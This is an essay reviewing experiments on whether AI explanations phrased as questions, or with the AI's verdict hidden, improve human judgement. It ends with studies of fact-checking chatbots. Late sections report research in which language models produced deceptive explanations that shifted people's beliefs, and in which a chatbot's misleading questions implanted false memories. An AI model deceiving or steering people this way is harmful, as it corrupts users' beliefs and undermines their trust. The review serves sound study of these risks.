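This reply has limits, because unpleasant things are not generally helpful, and a designer who treats every complaint as a sign of success cannot learn that the questions are bad. Complaints about time also differ from complaints about content. The Tsinghua students complained that explaining their reasoning was slow, but doing so could still have helped them. The spine clinicians complained that some questions were about things they always checked. If so, those questions could hardly have helped them.

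The case for questions is also stronger in education than in one-off advice, because a student who struggles with a problem can use what she learns many times. Someone choosing a meal or a mortgage wants to get this decision right and may never face it again, so the extra effort may not be worthwhile.

Supporters can also reply that the effort questions demand is not fixed. In the formula, checking is most worthwhile when it takes little effort and mistakes are likely or serious, so a system could ask one short question instead of several, and only about decisions that matter. If it could pick out a third of the doctor's acceptances that contained two-thirds of her mistakes, she would see about 31 questions per 100 decisions instead of 92, and one in eight would follow a mistake instead of one in 15.

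Research by Zana Buçinca and Krzysztof Gajos, described by Harvard's engineering school, suggests that adapting support to the moment can help. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to select the kind of support people received. In two experiments, people made significantly better decisions when the program selected support to improve their accuracy than when they were always given the AI's answer. This is evidence for adapting support in general, but it does not show that a question was the best choice at any particular moment.

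To choose when to ask a question, an AI system needs some sign that a decision may be wrong. It could use its own uncertainty, but then it would not ask questions when it was confidently mistaken, and people may be especially likely to accept mistakes that come with high confidence.

Designers could meet the objection about missing knowledge more simply by supplying the knowledge, but the question would then require less of the effort that supporters expect to produce the benefit. Instead of asking how the rice would raise blood sugar, the system could state that one meal has 61 grams of carbohydrate and the other 35, and ask which would raise blood sugar more. Most people could answer that in a few seconds, because the system has already stated most of the reason and they only have to compare two numbers. The easier designers make a question to answer, the closer it comes to a declarative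 explanation.

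## Does the question do the work, or the missing answer?

In the MIT experiment, the question version also left out the AI's verdict, so either the question or the missing verdict could have produced the gain. Microsoft recommends placing questions alongside AI output, but if people did better because they couldn't see a verdict, a question beside a visible answer may not help them.

### Five differences between a question and a statement

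The Mill Road argument is that speed cameras caused a fall in burglaries. Suppose an AI system responds with a statement and no verdict: "Burglaries may have fallen across the whole town in the same months." Each row below changes one thing about that response.

| What changes | New version |
|---|---|
| Grammatical form | "Could burglaries have fallen across the whole town in the same months?" |
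| Verdict | "This argument is flawed. Burglaries may have fallen across the whole town in the same months." |
| Amount of information | "Burglaries may have fallen across the whole town in the same months. The newspaper gives figures for Mill Road only." |
| Required reply | The original statement, with a box that the reader must fill in before moving on |
| Hint | "Burglaries may or may not have fallen across the whole town in the same months." |

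These differences overlap a little. For example, a visible verdict makes a hint redundant, and people may silently answer a question even when the interface doesn't require a reply. A researcher can still change one and hold the others nearly constant, but the MIT comparison changed several at once.

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) say in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that the same problem affects research on AI explanations in general. They treat an interface as a collection of "reasoning cues", separate pieces of information that can each influence a decision. They use this idea to examine two seemingly contradictory studies, one favouring explanations that show similar examples and the other favouring explanations that point to features of the case.

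In the study where examples worked better, people saw several examples and whether the AI had judged each one correctly. In the study where features worked better, which used chest X-rays, the feature explanation highlighted one region of the image, while the example explanation showed a single similar case. In both studies, the more successful explanation included extra help, so neither could show that its type of explanation was better in itself. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest removing cues from a single system one at a time to see which ones help.

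### Reasons without a verdict

Some of the best evidence that leaving out the AI's verdict can matter comes from experiments that didn't use MIT-style questions. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. A simulated AI gave its reasons as short statements, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat". For each nutrition fact, participants judged one pair of meals before getting any help, one with help, and one afterwards without help to test what they had learned. The researchers randomised which pair filled each role and mixed pairs about different facts.

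Gajos and Mamykina scored improvement as a share of the improvement possible, so a person who went from 50% to 75% correct would score 0.5. The table shows the average score for each version of the AI. The figures in brackets are for the same people on facts where they had no AI help and were told only whether their answers were right.

| What the AI showed | Gain with help | Gain on the learning test |
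|---|---|---|
| Verdict and reason | 0.34 (0.17) | 0.21 (0.19) |
| Verdict and reason, after the person had answered | 0.39 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.16) |
| Reason only | 0.42 (0.16) | 0.34 (0.14) |

All three versions improved decisions at the time, but people learned detectably more than without AI only when they saw the reason alone. To use the fact about avocados, they had to work out for themselves which meal it favoured. A statement without a verdict can therefore produce the kind of engagement that supporters attribute to questions. The middle row also suggests that making people answer first is not enough if a verdict follows.

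Each row comes from a separate experiment, so comparisons between rows are less reliable than comparisons within a row. Most participants in the verdict-and-reason experiment were volunteers, while most in the reason-only experiment were paid crowd workers. This difference probably doesn't explain the result, because Gajos and Mamykina repeated the reason-only experiment with at least 270 volunteers and reached the same conclusions.

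The green arrows are harder to dismiss as a cause. They pointed to the explanation in the reason-only version but to the recommended answer in the others, which may have led people to read the explanation more carefully. The AI was also always right, as in the MIT experiment. People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking learned more from reasons alone than people who didn't (0.39 compared with 0.26), so hiding the answer may help some users much more than others.

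In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) compared showing the AI's verdict with hiding it in one experiment, using an AI that was wrong half the time. Their 302 participants judged whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The evidence showed how strongly features such as a house's age and location counted for or against a price.

| What participants saw | Agreed with right predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions | Gap, in points |
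|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and the evidence for it | 82% | 74% | 8 |
| The same evidence, verdict hidden | 59% | 54% | 5 |
| Evidence on all three prices, verdict hidden | 76% | 53% | 22 |

Hiding the verdict made people agree less with the AI whether it was right or wrong, and the difference in agreement between the two cases did not grow. Another 95 people explained their choices in writing, and their comments suggest why. When the verdict was hidden, people could not tell which price the evidence was about, so many ignored it and judged the house themselves. People shown the fact about avocados did not have this problem, because they already knew which nutrient they were comparing.

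The gap was much wider when people saw evidence on every price. This version put into practice a proposal from Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), which describes two imaginary advisers. Bluster announces an answer and defends it. Prudence asks what you propose, gives evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise, but rarely offers an opinion. At a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, though preferences don't show which adviser would lead to better decisions.

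Miller argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option and takes away their control over which options to examine. He intends his alternative for important, infrequent decisions in which a person is accountable and has time to explore. Prudence, the adviser in his example, asks a question only to find out which option to discuss. On this account, people benefit from seeing the evidence for and against each option without a recommendation, and that evidence can come as statements rather than questions.

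A later test was less encouraging. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. He scored the estimates by their average squared error, so lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. People scored 0.200 with no help, 0.173 with only the AI's estimate, 0.185 with only the evidence for and against, and 0.201 with both. A fifth group, who could click to open the evidence, scored 0.230.

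None of these differences was statistically significant. With only four judgements per person, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. But evidence did slow people down, and only 63% of those who had to click for it opened it for all four individuals. Together, these experiments suggest that hiding the verdict makes people defer less, but improves their judgement only if they can understand the remaining reasons and bother to use them.

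### Challenges and replies without questions

Designers can also challenge people without hiding the AI's suggestion or asking a question. *It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested "provocations", critiques of up to two sentences worded as plain factual warnings. Twenty-four spreadsheet users drew up a shortlist of either charities for grants or films for a family film night. An AI suggested criteria for ranking the options, and half the participants saw a provocation next to each criterion. One provocation warned that a criterion might exclude grants that helped children indirectly.

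Participants thought aloud as they worked, and the provocations prompted some of them to think. One realised that new charities might not have had time to build a record of past performance. Another decided that box-office takings measured a film's popularity more than its quality. So a statement can prompt critical thinking even when people can see the AI's suggestion.

The overall measures showed no clear benefit. People given provocations produced more varied shortlists and voiced more reflections, but neither difference was statistically significant, and they rated their own reflection no higher. They also agreed less with the statement "I considered the possibility that the AI suggestion could be wrong", averaging 3.1 out of 5 versus 4.1 in the other group. This difference could be due to chance, since the researchers compared many questionnaire items, or people may have assumed that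 the provocations had already caught the AI's mistakes. The study did not test provocations phrased as questions, so it does not show whether "Could this exclude grants that help children indirectly?" would have worked better.

What a statement explains may matter as much as its form. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports a 628-person experiment in which statements that addressed a person's likely mistake improved unaided decisions more than statements that only defended the AI's choice.

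Making people reply could matter more than asking them a question. In the learning research, instructions to explain worked about as well as questions. In *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, von Davier and Forlizzi (2026) reach a related conclusion from building two AI tools, one for interpreting art and one for privacy risks. They think challenges support critical thinking when the challenges are specific to the subject and the interaction depends on what the user contributes. Their evidence is user feedback and their own observations, which cannot separate the effect of contributing from the effect of a good challenge.

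Le and colleagues collected written reasons in a separate experiment because having to explain a choice makes people think harder about it, which could have changed the main results. A fair comparison of questions and statements would also need to control for this effect, by having either everyone or nobody write a reply.

### When the wording gives away the answer

If people learn to read "does it follow that...?" as "flawed", they can infer the AI's verdict from the question even when the screen doesn't state it. The MIT gain could then have come from that implied verdict.

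Sivaraman and colleagues' study suggests that just mentioning a treatment may influence a doctor's decision. Twenty-five doctors in specialist training decided how to treat patients with sepsis. For one patient, 12 of the 19 who saw an AI display that mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid, considered giving them, compared with one of the six who had no AI. Nine of those 12 then chose diuretics. With so few doctors, chance could explain the gap, and some displays also gave predicted risks or other doctors' choices. But one doctor said they "wouldn't necessarily have thought about [diuretics]" otherwise.

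"Have you considered diuretics?" might work in the same way. The question could help a doctor who had forgotten that option and judges it carefully once reminded, but people may take the mention as a recommendation. Statements carry the same risk. Le and colleagues describe a house for which the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price, although the correct answer was "high". Every participant who saw the evidence on all three prices chose "medium".

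To detect hint-following, researchers can separate how well people distinguish flawed from valid arguments from how readily they say "flawed". Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use two measures from signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements. With h and f again as the shares of flawed and valid arguments that people call flawed, these are

sensitivity: d′ = Z(h) − Z(f)

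threshold: c = −½ × [Z(h) + Z(f)]

Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means people need less evidence to say "flawed". In the earlier example of people who only became more suspicious (h rose from 0.50 to 0.70 and f from 0.30 to 0.50), sensitivity (d′) stays at 0.52, while the threshold (c) falls from 0.26 to −0.26.

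Benk and Miller found a similar pattern with explicit recommendations. In their study, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some without AI and others with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ reliably between the groups. But people who saw recommendations had thresholds 0.19 to 0.34 lower than people without AI, meaning they needed less evidence to say the theme was present. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as those without AI. If questions also lowered the threshold, that would suggest they act as implicit recommendations.

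A steady threshold would not rule out hint-following, however. A system might ask "Does that really follow?" about flawed arguments and "Doesn't that follow?" about valid ones. Anyone who followed the wording would do well on both, and d′ would rise without any reasoning. Researchers could expose this by making some questions lean the wrong way. Let g be the share of judgements in which people simply follow the hint, and r their accuracy when they reason instead. Then

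accuracy with correct hints = g + (1 − g) × r

accuracy with wrong hints = (1 − g) × r

Subtracting people's accuracy with wrong hints from their accuracy with correct hints gives g, the share of judgements in which they follow the hint. If people scored 80% with correct hints and 50% with wrong ones, g would be 30%, and they would be reasoning with about 71% accuracy in the rest. The calculation assumes that hints don't affect people's reasoning. Researchers could test this by including neutrally worded questions and checking whether people score about 71% on them.

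An easier check is to show people the questions without the arguments. If they can still guess which arguments are flawed, the wording gives away the answer. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) formalize this check in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They calculate how much better an ideal decision-maker could do with only the explanation than with no information about the case. For a leading question, that improvement would be large even without the argument.

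### An experiment that could settle it

To separate the effect of the question from the effect of hiding the verdict, researchers would need four groups: statements with the verdict, statements without it, questions with the verdict, and questions without it. The table gives invented accuracy figures for three possible results.

| What does the work | Statement, verdict shown | Statement, verdict hidden | Question, verdict shown | Question, verdict hidden |
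|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question form | 60% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Only the missing verdict | 60% | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| The two in combination | 60% | 60% | 60% | 70% |

The MIT experiment compared only the outer two groups. Those groups score 60% and 70% in every row of the table, so the result fits all three possibilities. Gajos and Mamykina tested statements with and without a verdict, but in separate experiments. The diabetes experiment by Chen, Luo and Sra tested questions with the recommendation visible. These experiments used different tasks and participants, so combining their results would not reliably fill in the table.

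The content would have to match across the four groups, which is difficult because rewording a statement as a question can remove information. "Burglaries fell across the whole town" supplies a fact that "Did burglaries fall across the whole town?" leaves out. A statement may also spell out a conclusion that the question leaves to the reader. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation derived only from the case and the AI's prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. It can help real people because they don't notice everything in front of them. Two versions could therefore be equally informative in theory while one leaves the reader less to work out, so researchers would need to match the reasoning steps in each version as well as the facts.

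The AI should also be wrong some of the time. When its verdict is hidden, an error would mean raising a consideration that does not undermine the argument, or missing one that does. For example, it might ask whether burglaries fell across the whole town, even though the study already compared towns with and without cameras. With equal numbers of flawed and valid arguments, researchers could calculate d′ and c for each group.

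*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows why it helps to vary two features independently in this way. The study varied whether advice came with an explanation and whether it came as a single recommendation or in separate parts. Splitting the advice into parts measurably reduced how often people overrode wrong recommendations, but adding explanations did not. If the researchers had introduced both features together, they could not have told which one caused the reduction.

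As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have independently varied whether the explanation is a question or a statement and whether the AI's verdict is shown, while keeping the content the same and including some wrong advice. Kornowicz comes closest. His first four groups covered every combination of showing or hiding the AI's estimate and the evidence, and his AI was sometimes wrong, but he presented all the evidence as statements.

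The full experiment would need more people than most studies in this field recruit. The MIT experiment had 204. Suppose each participant in the full experiment judged 20 arguments and scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Researchers would need about 280 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point advantage for questions, averaged over visible and hidden verdicts. They would need about 1,130 to have the same chance of detecting a five-point difference in that advantage between visible and hidden verdicts.

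## Do questions help when the AI is wrong?

The AI in the 2023 MIT experiment was always right, so the experiment could not show whether questions protect people from bad advice. Questions could even make bad advice more harmful. The system that Danry and colleagues tested builds its questions from its own classification, so a wrong classification would produce a question about the wrong thing. A leading question can steer people to a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

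### A question built on a mistake

Suppose a council randomly chooses 20 of the 40 streets with the most burglaries and installs speed cameras on them. Burglaries then fall by 30% on those streets and by 5% on the other 20. A report concludes that the cameras reduced burglary where the council installed them. This argument is much stronger than the Mill Road one, because a fall across the whole town would have affected both sets of streets. But an AI checker mistakes it for the Mill Road argument, classifies it as flawed and asks, "If burglaries were falling across the whole town, would the fall on these streets show that the cameras worked?"

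A hurried reader will probably answer "no" and reject a good argument for a flaw it doesn't have. A declarative explanation, such as "This argument ignores a possible fall across the whole town", could mislead the same reader, but it is a claim the reader can check and find false. The question makes no claim, and readers may be slower to doubt an objection they supplied themselves. But a reader who notices the figures for the other 20 streets can answer "yes", which may feel easier than contradicting an AI's verdict.

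The same question can also distract people from a real flaw. Suppose the report had concluded that cameras on every street in town would cut burglary by 30%. That doesn't follow, because the council tested cameras only on its worst-hit streets, and some burglars may have moved to streets outside the test. A careful reader considers the checker's question and correctly sees that the comparison streets rule out a town-wide fall as the explanation. She may then feel that the argument is sound, even though the question didn't address the flawed step.

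If an AI checker misses a flaw in an argument, it may not show a question. Readers who are used to seeing questions beside flawed arguments could then assume the argument is sound.

The earlier formulas for hint-following show how much people's reasoning would have to improve to make up for misleading questions. Let g be the share of judgements in which people follow the question's hint, r their accuracy when they reason instead, and p the share of questions that point the right way. Then

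accuracy = p·g + (1 − g)·r

If questions leave people's reasoning unchanged, they change accuracy by g × (p − r). When p = 1, as in the MIT experiment, this is a gain for anyone who sometimes makes mistakes and sometimes follows hints. When the AI is wrong, people can be right only if they don't follow the hint. Someone who is right 60% of the time without questions and follows 30% of hints would then need to reason with about 86% accuracy to break even (0.60 ÷ 0.70). If she followed only 10% of hints, 67% would be enough. A less leading question therefore needs to improve reasoning much less to avoid lowering accuracy when the AI is wrong.

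### Making people think before they accept advice

Research on cognitive forcing provided early evidence that an interface can reduce overreliance. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 crowd workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. Participants chose both ingredients from lists of about ten.

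A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, giving the carbohydrate reduction and similarity of flavour as reasons. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one. Some participants saw the suggestion and reasons immediately. In the cognitive forcing conditions, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

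| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy a lot, and cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of the loss. Overall accuracy hardly changed, however, because most of this gain was cancelled on the meals where the AI was right. Accuracy on those meals must have fallen from about 72% to 67%, calculating from the averages. For the complete decision, including the choice of replacement, people followed wrong advice 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

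Buçinca and colleagues found that, on meals where the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. This finding comes from correlations, and people who catch an AI's mistakes have good reason to trust it less. Average trust was only slightly lower with forcing designs (3.72 out of 5) than without them (3.91), as was willingness to use the system often (3.62 and 3.78). Neither difference was statistically significant, although people did find the forcing designs more complex.

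The benefits also varied with how much people enjoyed effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people who enjoyed it more, and from 3% to 6% among the rest, though the second increase could be due to chance. The two groups gained similar amounts on the easier step of choosing what to remove, 21 and 17 percentage points respectively. People who enjoyed effortful thinking more trusted and liked the forcing designs less than immediate advice, while the others rated both about equally.

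These designs changed when or whether people saw the AI's advice, but the reasons were always given as statements rather than questions. Later writers sometimes describe the experiment as closer to questioning than it was. For example, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) say it required people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but none of the three forcing designs did that.

### Questions about an AI's plan

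Ghosh and colleagues' own experiment comes closer to question-form explanations. In July and August 2025, 214 people reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising council minutes. Each task came with the AI's plan, usually in six steps, and a draft that followed it. The researchers planted errors in three of the plans. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one had irrelevant steps.

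After seeing the plan and draft, each participant received one of four treatments:

- An assumptions prompt had them pick a step and say what the AI must have assumed in choosing it.
- A what-if prompt had them pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A combined version used both prompts.
- The control group just clicked "Proceed".

Participants then wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers counted accepting work with a planted error as overreliance. Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions prompt, which targeted skill in analysing arguments, and highest with the what-if prompt, which targeted skill in testing hypotheses. The difference between these two prompts was statistically significant, and the reported effect size implies a gap of at most about 20 percentage points. But neither prompt differed significantly from the control group,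 so the main analysis does not show that asking about assumptions was better than asking nothing.

The evidence on mental load is also limited. The four groups found the tasks about equally demanding. Participants rated the assumptions prompt as the least demanding of the three prompts, but only its difference from the combined version was statistically significant. They found the combined version the most helpful, although it did not produce the least overreliance.

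A second analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between tasks and participants, seems to contradict the first. Adjusted accuracy was 33% with the assumptions prompt, 52% in the control group and 58% with the what-if prompt. Ghosh and colleagues describe these results as consistent with the main ones, but the order of the groups is reversed. People also did better on tasks with planted errors in the adjusted analysis, but worse in the unadjusted results.

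The simplest explanation for both reversals is that the researchers accidentally modelled wrong answers instead of right ones. Accuracy would then be 67% with the assumptions prompt and 48% in the control group, which would make the prompt look very useful. But two tests of whether that difference could be due to chance gave conflicting results (p = 0.002 and p = 0.33). Until someone corrects or repeats the analysis, the comparison between the two prompts is more trustworthy than any comparison with the control group.

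Ghosh and colleagues think the assumptions prompt did better because a plan's assumptions are already there to find, while a what-if question requires people to imagine a different plan and trace its consequences. The wording may also matter, because "What would happen if this step failed?" presupposes that the step belongs in the plan, while "What did the AI assume here?" prompts people to consider whether the assumption is true. In separate interviews, one participant who didn't know how to start checking a draft noticed, when prompted to look for assumptions, that the AI seemed to rely on information the task had not supplied.

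That participant found a possible problem without a hint from a system that had already detected it. The same type of prompt accompanied every step, and participants chose which steps to examine. Such questions don't depend on a correct classification, so they can't mislead people the way the question about the council's streets did. But prompts about the steps in a plan give people little help in noticing a missing step.

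### When questions make people check less

Assistants increasingly ask clarifying questions about the user's preferences before they answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether these questions change how people check the answer. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, from a set of six that included buying earbuds, renting a flat and arranging a group dinner.

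Each scenario had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference left open. For example, someone buying a smart lock needed it installed within a week, but could install it themselves or have someone else do it. Half of the participants answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant responded, while the other half got a response straight away.

Every participant received one correct response and two that each broke one requirement. For example, a faulty response might recommend a lock that the buyer could fit personally, as requested, but that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could catch the error by comparing the response with the requirements, which stayed on the screen. The researchers also promised a small bonus for careful answers, without mentioning errors.

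People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading each response, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 76% of correct responses unchanged, compared with 61% for the others. The table shows the results for faulty responses. Its last two columns split the question group's results by where the error was.

| | No questions | Questions first | Error in a part the questions covered | Error in the other part |
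|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole response | 39% | 52% | 60% | 43% |
| Accepted the faulty paragraph | 57% | 66% | 72% | 59% |
| Named the error in a written request | 38% | 30% | 23% | 37% |

People who had answered questions accepted more faulty paragraphs than people who had not, mostly in the parts the questions had covered. Elsewhere, the two groups accepted faulty paragraphs about equally often. The question group also felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, though they did not trust the assistant more in general.

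Clarifying questions barely changed how well people told correct responses from faulty ones. People accepted correct responses more often than faulty ones by 22 percentage points without questions and by 24 with them. The questions mostly made people more willing to accept any response, whether correct or faulty.

Some of that readiness was reasonable. The questions made responses fit people's preferences better, and requests for a different option on grounds of taste fell from 19% to 11%. Someone who wasn't asked questions might have rejected a faulty response because they disliked the option, without noticing the error. On the stricter measure of whether people named the error, the overall fall from 38% to 30% could be due to chance. The difference within the question group, between 23% and 37%, was statistically significant, so the evidence that people miss errors near a question's topic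 is stronger than the evidence that clarifying questions make them miss more errors overall.

At the end of the study, the researchers explained the planted errors and asked participants whether they had noticed them. People who said they had noticed an error accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. Those who said they had only suspected something accepted it 90% of the time, almost as often as those who said they had noticed nothing (92%). People may misremember what they noticed, but the pattern suggests that a question meant to raise doubts has to do more than make people vaguely uneasy. It probably has to help them find the error.

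### Questions about preferences and questions about reasons

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop in checking. The first draws on research into how people in conversation ask, answer and acknowledge until they are satisfied that they understand each other. When an assistant asks how you want to install a lock and then follows your answer, that part of the decision can feel settled, even though you never discussed the delivery date. The second is that people skim a recommendation that visibly reflects their own choice. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the assistant tailored the same parts that it asked about.

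A question about reasons could have the opposite effect from a preference question because it can require the user to evaluate the assistant's work. When the assistant asks whether the buyer wants to fit the lock herself, her answer gives it information only she has, so she cannot be wrong and has nothing to check. If the assistant instead presents its plan and asks, "Which parts of this plan could miss your one-week deadline?", she has to compare the plan with the deadline. She may answer incorrectly, but a correct answer exposes the assistant's mistake.

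Timing also matters. The clarifying questions came before there was any recommendation to examine. Zheng and colleagues suggest following a recommendation with a question that prompts people to revisit their requirements, but did not test this.

But questions about reasons may have the same problem. The reader who correctly dismissed a town-wide fall in burglaries could feel she had dealt with the argument, just as the lock buyer felt she had dealt with installation. If so, a question would increase scrutiny of the step it mentions and reduce scrutiny of everything else. Researchers could test this by placing errors both inside and outside a question's topic, as Zheng and colleagues did, but with questions about the AI's reasoning.

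### Persuasive reasons and misleading questions

The danger of wrong advice also depends on how persuasive the alternative is, and stated reasons for a false verdict can be very persuasive. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the deceptive-explanations experiment mentioned earlier. The 589 participants rated their belief in 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw AI feedback, and could then revise their ratings. Some received only a verdict, and others also received a written reason. Both groups got both honest and deceptive feedback.

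A wrong verdict without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive reason raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The reasons were generated by GPT-3, a much weaker language model than those in use in 2026, though the researchers had selected the better ones.

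For false headlines, deceptive reasons were 0.35 points less convincing when they did not logically support the verdict. That is about as much as deceptive reasons had added on average. Some readers apparently noticed the faulty logic without help, and a question such as "Does that follow?" might lead more of them to notice it. However, Danry and colleagues did not find that faulty logic made deceptive reasons less convincing for true headlines.

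A question about logic would also fail to expose a false reason that supports its conclusion. An AI might say that a vaccine factory is a major polluter because it emits more carbon than every power station in the country. The reason is false, but the conclusion follows from it. Someone asked only whether the conclusion follows should answer "yes", and may then believe the claim more firmly. To catch this error, the question would have to be about the evidence, such as "How could you check the emissions figure?"

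The experiment did not test questions, so it cannot show whether they would have deceived people less. Its researchers, who include three of the four behind the 2023 experiment, warn that questions could deceive people more. They say that a deceptive system that works through a person's own reasoning might be harder to detect, and that misleading questions could create false memories.

That second concern has some experimental support. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) reports an experiment in which witnesses to a robbery answered questions, some of them misleading, such as one implying that the robbers had arrived by car. People interviewed by a generative chatbot formed nearly three times as many false memories as a control group, and about 1.7 times as many as people who answered misleading questions in a survey. A week later, false memories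 still affected 36.8% of responses in the chatbot group.

Besides asking questions, the chatbot told people that their wrong answers were correct. But the survey, which had no chatbot, still produced more false memories than the control condition, so misleading questions can do harm by themselves. Witnesses are especially vulnerable because they cannot look at the event again, whereas a reader can go back to an argument and compare it with the question. After reading a misleading question, though, she may think she doesn't need to.

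### Which results apply directly

A direct test would need explanations framed as questions, an AI that is sometimes wrong, and a comparison with the same reasons given as statements. The table sorts the evidence by these features.

| Evidence | Questions about reasons | AI sometimes wrong | Comparison with stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 MIT experiment | Yes | No | Yes |
| Diabetes-meal experiment | Yes, but not built from the AI's reasons | Yes | Yes, but with different content |
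| Buçinca and colleagues | No | Yes | No, all reasons were statements |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Yes, about the AI's plan | Yes | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | No, about preferences | Yes | No |
| Danry and colleagues (2025) | No | Yes | No, all reasons were statements |

The diabetes-meal experiment by Chen, Luo and Sra comes closest to a direct test, but its results conflict, so the effect of questions remains unclear. The plan-review experiment provides the best evidence on questions that do not require the AI to locate its own error. It gives some reason to prefer asking about assumptions over asking what would happen if a step failed, but it cannot show that either kind of question is better than stating the same concerns.

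Explanations that state reasons are a fairly low standard for questions to beat. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong.

Researchers could test whether questions do better by repeating the MIT experiment with a checker that misclassifies some of the arguments. They would need to report separate results for cases where the checker questions a sound argument, misses a flaw, or asks about the wrong step in a flawed argument. A question might do little harm in one case and a lot in another, and an average would hide the difference.

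## Does better reasoning last once the AI is gone?

Supporters of question-form explanations often hope that the benefits will last beyond the immediate decision. They argue that people who work out an inference for themselves will be able to do it again without help. Most of the experiments described so far cannot test this, because they end once people have decided with the AI present.

Suppose a reader judges the Mill Road argument while an AI asks her about burglaries in the rest of the town. Assisted accuracy measures whether she judges it correctly with the question on the screen. Unassisted accuracy on new items measures whether she later spots the same flaw alone, say in a claim that a school's exam results rose because it introduced uniforms. The items have to be new because she might remember the answer about Mill Road. Persistence is whether she keeps working on a hard argument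 or gives up. An AI system could improve assisted accuracy and harm the other two. The delay before the test also matters, since a skill she shows after five minutes may be gone in a week.

### A Socratic fact-checker, one week later

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a direct test, a preregistered experiment with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. Participants judged genuine news photographs, some with false captions. One caption misidentified Volodymyr Zelensky, pictured with Singapore's president, as New Zealand's prime minister.

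One group got a written fact-check with a declarative explanation. Another talked to a chatbot that asked about the picture, the caption, the source and the surrounding evidence, and gave its verdict only at the end. A third group got links to sources, and a control group read unrelated news. A week later, participants judged more captions without help.

The chatbot improved discernment at first, but only by about 0.07 points on a 1-to-5 scale. The written explanation had less than half that effect, and its effect could be due to chance. The difference between the two effects could also be due to chance. All three kinds of help reduced people's willingness to share false claims by almost the same amount.

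A week later, the chatbot's advantage had disappeared. The chatbot group's score had fallen by 0.10 points relative to the control group (p = 0.09), while the other two groups' scores had barely changed. Jaidka and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have done some harm, especially in India, where the decline was about as large on claims the chatbot had never discussed. But they measured the decline from scores that the chatbot had just raised. A return to the control group's level would account for about 0.07 of the 0.10-point fall, and the remaining 0.03 is well within the margin of error. A separate analysis of answers from later in the second session pointed to harm in India, a benefit in the United States and no effect in Singapore, but none of these results was statistically significant.

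The experiment therefore found no evidence of a lasting skill and only weak evidence of harm, but it may not have been a fair test of questions. Conversations averaged 3.4 messages, too few for a five-step dialogue, so many people must have stopped early. In Singapore, the typical participant spent under a minute on the fact-checking page. Some participants complained that the chatbot was slow or kept repeating itself. The few who wrote something substantial at the end mostly accepted the verdict ("I will accept this as fact") and said little about how they could have reached it themselves.

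The scoring is another reason for caution. The paper describes the six items as misinformation in one place and as a mix of true and false claims in another. If most were false, people could have raised their scores by becoming more suspicious of claims in general.

### A month of persuasive conversations

The MIT group behind the 2023 experiment has also run a longer study, though with an AI that mainly argued. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They discussed the same items with a chatbot, judged them again, and then judged new items alone. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people who were wrong, using evidence from a web search, and to reinforce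 the views of people who were right.

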